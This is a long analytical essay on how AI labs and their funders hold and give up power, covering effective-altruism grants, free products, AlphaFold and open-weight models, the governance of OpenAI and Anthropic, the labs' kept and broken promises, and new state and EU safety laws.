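Donors connected to effective altruism have shaped the study of AI risk more than any other donors. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, began funding the field when few others would. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president.

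That grant openly gave the donor power over the recipient, but the power turned out to be limited. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted with the majority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within five days, after investors and most of the staff took his side.

Critics of the movement disagree about what it has done wrong. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favor it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argues that the movement's money draws attention to speculative dangers and away from people whom AI already harms. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Lechterman's objection applies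 here because most voters did not know who was paying the staff who advised their representatives.

Defenders reply that the donors were early to address a problem that many experts now take seriously, which is what Reich hopes foundations will do. Horizon says its funders do not direct its fellows. Defenders also point out that groups in the movement supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large AI developers liable for some disasters. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic declined to support the original version, so the campaigners were evidently not acting on the labs' instructions. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

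This is good evidence against the cruder charge that the movement is a front for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about influence, because a sincere and independent donor can still decide which questions a young field studies. If one donor funds eight of ten organizations that warn of the same danger, officials should not treat their warnings as ten independent opinions. They should judge the arguments on their merits, and be equally cautious about counting agreement among groups that AI companies fund to argue for light regulation.

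### Gifts that transfer power

A gift moves power away from the donor if the donor cannot take it back, sets no conditions, lets recipients decide how to use it and keeps no voting power in the company behind the fortune, but few gifts meet all four requirements.

| Gift | Irrevocable? | No strings? | Do recipients decide? | Does the donor give up votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | No | Not settled | Not settled | No, they keep 50.1% |
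| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No, Anthropic owns it | Not settled | No, Anthropic's board does | No, the founders keep 50.1% |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants to 163 nonprofits | Yes, once paid | Nearly | Yes, within the theme | No, it still appoints OpenAI's board |
| Malaria nets for Congo | Mostly | No, it pays for nets | Partly | The money carried no votes |
| MacKenzie Scott's gifts | Yes | Nearly | Yes | She had none to give up |

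(When Scott and Jeff Bezos divorced, he kept the votes on her Amazon shares.)

The malaria grant does poorly on two of these tests, but the evidence that it will save lives is better than for anything else in the table. A donor may have to choose between giving up more control and doing more measurable good. Donors give up more control when they fund GiveDirectly's cash transfers than when they fund nets, because each household decides what to buy. The case for keeping control is weaker when the donor knows no more than the recipients, or when the gift affects public policy.

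The timing of payments also affects the donor's power. A charity that receives ten years of funding at once can criticize the donor more freely than one that must reapply every year. Even when a gift is unconditional, the donor still chooses who receives it.

Donors can give up that choice too. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heir, gave €25 million, most of her inheritance, to a panel of 50 residents selected to reflect the country's population. She had no veto, and the panel divided the money among 77 organizations. Anthropic's fund is more than 2,000 times as large, and a similar panel might struggle to evaluate medical research or programs abroad. But Anthropic has not decided how the fund will be governed, so it could still give people outside the company the final say over at least part of the money.

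## Whether free AI products and open research are public goods

A lab that publishes a model or a database lets anyone benefit, whereas a donor chooses who receives a gift. Defenders of the labs count these releases, along with free chatbots, in the companies' favor. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A lighthouse is the usual example, because its light can guide any number of ships and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who refuses to pay. A loaf of bread is useful but isn't a public good, because eating it leaves less for others and a baker can easily withhold it from people who don't pay.

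Free chatbot access fails both tests too. Each answer takes computing power that the company could have used for someone else, which is why free users face limits. The company can also close an account or leave a country. Free accounts for scientists and schools fail more obviously, because the company also decides who qualifies. Anthropic is offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted use of Claude for one year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Google is giving 200 European scientists access to its frontier models (Tech.eu, *Google to provide 200 European scientists access to its frontier models*, 2026). In November 2025, OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free for American schoolteachers until June 2027.

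Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are much more like the lighthouse. So are the protein structures that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, predicted with its AlphaFold system and published.

| What the lab gives | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the lab withdraw it? | Can the lab exclude people? | Does it create dependence on the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
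| Free chatbot access | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes | Some, and more as habits form |
| Free accounts for scientists and schools | Yes | Yes, and many have an end date | Yes, it decides who qualifies | Yes, if they build their work around one product |
| Open-weight models | No | No, but it can withhold the next one | Hardly, though large models are expensive to run | Little |
| AlphaFold 2's protein structures | No | No, others have copies | No | Very little |

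### How much of the value innovators keep

A product that is not a public good can still be worth far more to people than they pay for it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers.

When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as extra profit or cut its prices. Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming to estimate that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. On those figures, the inventor of a process that saves $100 a year keeps $7 in the first year and less than $1 a year after a decade, while customers continue to benefit.

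Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that innovation benefits the public, but weaker evidence that innovators deserve trust, because customers received most of the value through competition, whether or not the innovators were generous.

Leading AI companies may keep a larger share of the value they create than Nordhaus's 2.2%, which is an average across a whole economy, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Investors seem to expect this. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation were 2.2% of the value of its innovations, those innovations would be worth about $68 trillion, roughly twice the annual output of the United States. Part of the valuation, though, is an ordinary return on capital, which Nordhaus did not count as innovators' profit. Competition from rivals that match each new model within months also reduces the share the leaders can keep. And if AI replaces workers,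 some people who gain from lower prices will lose more in wages.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate for generative AI in the United States, $183 billion a year as of July 2026.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using an earlier round of the survey. In March 2026 the researchers asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to calculate that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from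 $116 billion in July 2025. The total later rose to $183 billion because the number of users grew, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. However, 12% of people refused even $500. The researchers did not count any value above $500, so their total is too low if those people meant their answers. But the question was hypothetical, and people may refuse money more readily when the offer isn't real. The participants also came from an online panel, so they may be keener on technology than other users.

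The survey is a poor guide to how much credit any one lab deserves, because its question was about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued AI.

People may also value a tool partly because everyone else has it. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that university students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while their peers stayed. They would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A student who uses AI mainly to keep up with classmates may also prefer that everyone give up chatbots, but would still add to the $183 billion.

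Most users probably gain more than they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with $14.2 billion, a forecast of what consumers worldwide would spend on generative AI in 2025. That comparison leaves out business customers, so it doesn't show what share of AI's total value the companies will keep. Anthropic alone passed $47 billion in annualized revenue in May from all its customers (Anthropic, 2026).

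### AlphaFold and the versions that followed

A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, and finding that shape by experiment can take a year or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the protein's chemical sequence. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a publicly funded European research institute, began publishing AlphaFold 2's predictions in July 2021. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures. Anyone may use them, even to develop a commercial drug, as long as they credit the source.

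*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, including over a million users in low- and middle-income countries. These are the company's own figures, and they count users without measuring what the users achieved.

AlphaFold 2's benefit to science is well established, but most of its benefit to patients has yet to appear. Before AlphaFold 2, scientists had solved the structures of only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a standard catalog. Its predictions supplied new information about the other 92%. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on the solved ones. But they found no shift toward those proteins in early drug development through 2024, according to NBER's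 *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). Drug companies may follow later, once basic research has linked more of these proteins to diseases.

*AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab study that Google DeepMind supported, was more favorable on one point. It found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures, a result that Hassabis and colleagues cite. Hill and Stein, however, found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed, so AlphaFold may have appealed most to scientists who were already productive. Innovation Growth Lab kept control of its analysis and calls its findings "not conclusive".

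Google has attached more conditions to later systems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with potential drugs. Its code is open, but running it requires trained parameters, and Google DeepMind grants access to those at its "sole discretion", according to its *AlphaFold 3* instructions. Google's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, allows only non-commercial use.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced an even more powerful system called IsoDDE and kept it entirely private. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called it a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic's deals with several large drug companies give it an obvious reason for secrecy.

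Google has also become less open with its DNA models. Researchers can download the first AlphaGenome for non-commercial use, but Google has not released the weights of its November 2026 successor, according to *AlphaGenome 2*, an entry in Toolome's directory of biology software.

Google cannot take back what it has already published. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that DeepMind had disbanded the group, but the AlphaFold database is still online, and outside scientists have reproduced and extended much of the work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, developed an open system called Boltz-2.

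### Why open-weight models weaken a lab's hold

If a translation business runs on an open-weight model, its owner could move the model to another hosting company, and nobody else could alter or retire her copy. But she would still need someone else's hardware to run a large model. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs more than a terabyte of memory, far more than an office computer has.

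Open models do less to spread power if the best closed models stay well ahead, or if only companies with a lot of capital can profit from the open ones. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) raises both objections.

In late 2026, the leading open models are months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

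These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. None of these comparisons includes the labs' unreleased models.

A few months' delay hardly matters to a translator, who can save money by using a slightly older model. In September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Without one, people who use and modify these models cannot rebuild them or fully check what went into them.

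Companies usually have commercial reasons to release model weights. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both profit when more people run models, whoever made them. A company that is behind can use a release to win users and get free improvements from outsiders. It can also hurt rivals, which may have to cut prices to compete with a cheap and capable open model. A company with such motives may stop releasing models when that is no longer profitable, though people would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

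That permanence is also the main objection to open weights. A lab that discovers criminals using its closed model can block their accounts or add a filter, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that the danger is already practical, describing an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

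Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued in 2024 that critics should judge an open model's release by the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing software already pose. This is a good defense of a model that matches other open ones, but a much weaker defense of the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

### Other people's work and users' data

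Part of what the labs give away comes from other people's work. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists, many of them publicly funded, have deposited structures since 1971. Those scientists had agreed to share their results, and DeepMind shared its predictions too. Labs trained chatbots on books, journalism and websites, most of whose authors never agreed to this and received nothing.

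Vincent and colleagues worry that if AI companies can extract the value of an article without paying for it, fewer people will be able to afford to write articles. Eventually everyone, including the AI companies, would have less to learn from. They propose that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with the companies.

AI companies reply that training is fair use under American copyright law, because a model learns patterns instead of republishing the work. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup accepted this argument for books that Anthropic had bought, but not for the pirated copies it had kept in a library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. OpenAI has also argued to the British Parliament that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, which may be true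 but is also a reason to pay for that material.

Users of free chatbots also contribute, since OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on consumers' conversations unless the users opt out, a policy Anthropic adopted in 2025. Both companies answer that people have a choice, though many never change a default setting. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advertisers do not see users' chats or personal details and that ads will not appear beside sensitive topics such as health and politics. This limits what advertisers learn, but OpenAI still uses conversations to choose ads.

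### Which of them are gifts

Free ChatGPT is ordinary commerce, much like commercial television. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million pay, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the free version as "advertising-supported" and puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, or about $1 per weekly user. OpenAI probably gains more from free users who later subscribe or bring ChatGPT to work.

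Free accounts for scientists and schools are partly a gift and partly a way to win customers. The savings matter to a laboratory with little money, but after a year its scientists may have built their methods around Claude and may then pay to keep using it. The offer would be closer to a pure gift if it had no end date and the scientists could easily move their work to another model.

Companies usually release open-weight models for commercial reasons, but the models are close to a public good, and users owe the companies no further payment or loyalty.

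AlphaFold 2's predicted structures are the clearest gift. Google gained prestige from them and founded Isomorphic Labs the same year, but it gave up the chance to sell them, and unlike pledged shares, they have already reached the public. AlphaFold 3 is a gift to academic researchers, but drug companies cannot use it, and IsoDDE is an ordinary commercial product.

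## Whether AI companies' promises and governance bind them

Google's promises can be withdrawn, unlike the protein structures it has published. In 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it deleted both commitments from its AI principles.

A promise binds a company only if someone can enforce it against its leaders' wishes. That depends on who can overrule or dismiss those leaders, and on whether anyone has ever used that power to stop something profitable.

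| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Has anyone stopped something profitable that the leaders wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, which the nonprofit appoints | Partly: two state attorneys general did in 2025 |
| Anthropic | The board, a majority of which the trust elects | No publicly known case |
| Google | The board, but its founders can outvote all other shareholders | Employees did in 2018 |
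| Meta | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors | No publicly known case |
| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the vote | No publicly known case |

### OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

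An independent review later found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board would block a dangerous product. Still, the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not enforce the decision, because the company depended on people who wanted him back. Employees' refusal to cooperate, which can restrain a leader, protected Altman in this case.

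Outsiders had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had to be satisfied first. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, and in October the two officials let a revised version go ahead on several conditions:

- The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can remove them.
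- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. This is the best example of someone stopping a commercially valuable plan at any of the main labs.

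The leaders still got much of what they wanted. In 2019 OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Profits beyond the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the foundation about 26% of the company. If OpenAI's profits are large but not enormous, the foundation probably gains from the exchange, because under the old terms investors were paid first. If profits are as enormous as OpenAI's founders imagined in 2019, the public loses much of the money that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps.

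The new checks also depend on people close to the company. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. But under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. It is not publicly known to have done so.

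A power to halt releases may also come too late, because a lab can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) that governance of such internal use "appears absent", even though the most advanced systems will exist inside the labs first.

Musk tried to undo OpenAI's commercial turn in court. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have owed the nonprofit up to $150 billion. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court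 battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the court did not decide whether it had misused a charity's assets. The jury answered only questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

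### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That status mostly gives directors permission to put safety ahead of profit. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that it protects them if investors sue over such a decision. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so someone who loses a job to Claude cannot. At a listed company the size of Anthropic, the shareholders who sue must together own at least $2 million of stock.

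Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses a special share to choose four of the seven directors. Its trustees receive pay for their time but no stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this is meant to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest".

So far the trust's appointees have held a majority of the board, with four of its seven seats, for only a few weeks in the spring of 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined in April, and Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the charter in force before the company went public let the chief executive break a tie. The seventh seat was still empty in late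 October.

One of the trust's four seats also comes with a condition. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for the job, but it exempts companies in which one party controls the board, as Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

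This condition could matter a lot in a fight between the founders and the trust. The founders' voting majority elects three directors, and the trust can freely choose three. The seventh director would have the deciding vote, and employees might determine who that is. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had valuable shares at stake and sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might do the same, though many of them joined because of the company's stated mission and could turn against founders who abandoned it.

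Anthropic says sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". The founders helped choose the first group. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", which is the kind of gamble structural distrust is meant to avoid.

One recent departure shows how close the trust and the company can be. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonize its managers. The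 company could remove that reason by making trustees wait a few years before working there.

Shareholders may be able to override the trust. When Anthropic created it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the charter in force this October, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so if their votes count toward the supermajority, other shareholders could not reach one without them.

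Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes. The trust's power is also narrower than some reports suggested. Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. But the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise, and they receive advance notice of a few actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They could stop an action only through the directors they choose.

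The trust should become more powerful with time. The founders' special share lapses once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust's current members are the head of a global health charity, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and an astrophysicist.

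Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust or its directors stopped something profitable that the founders wanted. They may have done so privately, or the founders may have dropped plans they expected the directors to reject, but outsiders have no reason to assume either.

A long pause is becoming more expensive for Anthropic. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after the end of September. A director who proposed a long pause would have to explain how the company could pay for data centers it was not using.

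### Founder control at SpaceX, Meta and Google

Musk held nearly 80% of the votes at SpaceX, xAI's owner, before SpaceX went public. xAI was once a benefit corporation under Nevada law, but it dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, CNBC later reported. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose.

In 2019, about 68% of the votes from Meta's outside investors favored an independent chair, but the proposal failed because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. At Google, DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for a legal structure that would give their lab more independence. Google ended the talks in 2021.

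In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and their protests led Google not to renew its contract. Their influence has probably declined since then. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

Outsiders therefore have more formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google, Meta and SpaceX. If the founders of those three companies broke every promise they had made about AI, nobody inside the company could legally force them out.

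### Promises kept, weakened and broken

How the labs have acted is evidence for or against distrusting their leaders personally. The promises below are the ones worded clearly enough to check.

| Company | Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cap investors' returns (2019) | Removed the caps in 2025 | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI | Give 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI (2023) | Disbanded the team within a year, reportedly without ever giving it that much | Broken |
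| Anthropic | Stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026 | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Bar the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Refused a Pentagon demand to lift the limits in 2026 | Kept |
| Google | Build no AI for weapons (2018) | Deleted the pledge in 2025 | Withdrawn |
| Google | Publish safety information with major new models (2023) | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its first safety report | Late |
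| xAI | Finish its safety framework by May 2025 | Published it in August | Late |

A company that openly withdraws a promise treats the public better than one that quietly breaks it, because people can at least respond. But if a company can withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the promise is closer to a statement of current policy than a binding commitment.

Anthropic's change matters most to the argument about catastrophic risk because its promise to stop was the strictest any leading lab had made. Its leaders argued that stopping would help nobody if less careful rivals carried on. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it. The company had also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before releasing the first model the standard applied to.

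Other labs' safety frameworks also let them respond to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This protects a careful lab from losing to a reckless one, but if every lab adopts such a clause, the most reckless lab's releases can lead all the others to loosen their requirements.

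Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing in a similar way. Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. The delays Anthropic and OpenAI announced on November 30 are consistent with that reading.

### Pressure on employees and critics

The public can judge these promises only if people who know about broken ones are free to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements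 and let them keep their shares.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements are strong evidence for personal distrust, because they hid the kind of information outsiders needed. The company's quick reversal counts in its favor, though it came only after the press reported on the agreements. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, which it admitted in July 2024, when it said it would not enforce them. Meta went further in 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to stop a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company.

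OpenAI also used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring or policies, NBC News reported. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had supported part of Musk's case in court. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding these groups. That was a reasonable question to ask Encode, but OpenAI also demanded private messages about a California AI bill, which had little to do with Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, kept his job after writing publicly that the episode did not "seem great".

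Musk has treated critics at least as harshly. His company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech".

### Promises that were expensive to keep

Keeping a promise reveals little about a company's leaders when it costs the company little. Google kept a costly one in October 2018, when it withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required and might have lost anyway, so withdrawing probably cost it much less than $10 billion.

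Anthropic took a bigger risk in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic told a court that this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures. By then, OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

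The dispute also brought Anthropic admirers and new customers, and its valuation kept rising. Its leaders could not have counted on that when they refused, so their decision is good evidence that they will accept a large risk to keep some promises. But it does not reduce structural distrust, because no trustee, court or regulator made them refuse. The same people could have agreed to the Pentagon's terms, just as they later dropped the promise to stop training.

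### How independent scorecards rate the labs

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked promises more systematically. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers broke each commitment into specific actions and gave companies points for the actions they could confirm from public information.

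The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders could not tell whether those 11 companies had kept their word. A zero does not prove that a company's security was poor, because a company that protected its models well but published nothing would also score zero.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) grades eight companies on more than their promises, in six areas that include risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling superhuman AI. The institute's staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and organized them into 35 indicators. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including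 xAI and Meta, a D or D-. No company received higher than a D for its plans for controlling superhuman AI.

The institute is independent of the labs but not neutral about them. It called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, and Musk was an early donor. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The experts used judgment to turn documents into grades, so the small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is more reliable, though it partly reflects how much each company publishes. The index came out before Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training and before its dispute with the Pentagon, either of which might have changed Anthropic's grade.

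## Whether governments can hold AI companies to account

A poor grade from the Future of Life Institute may embarrass a lab, but the institute can't demand documents, fine anyone or stop a model's release. Governments can where the law allows it, but their powers over frontier AI are very new. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Union couldn't enforce its rules for the most powerful models until August.

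### What the safety laws require

Four laws matter most to the leading labs:

- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
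- Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also starts in January 2027. From 2028 large developers will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

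SB 53 makes some of the labs' voluntary promises enforceable. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a large developer can be liable for failing to publish a framework or for failing to follow its own. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to stop training.

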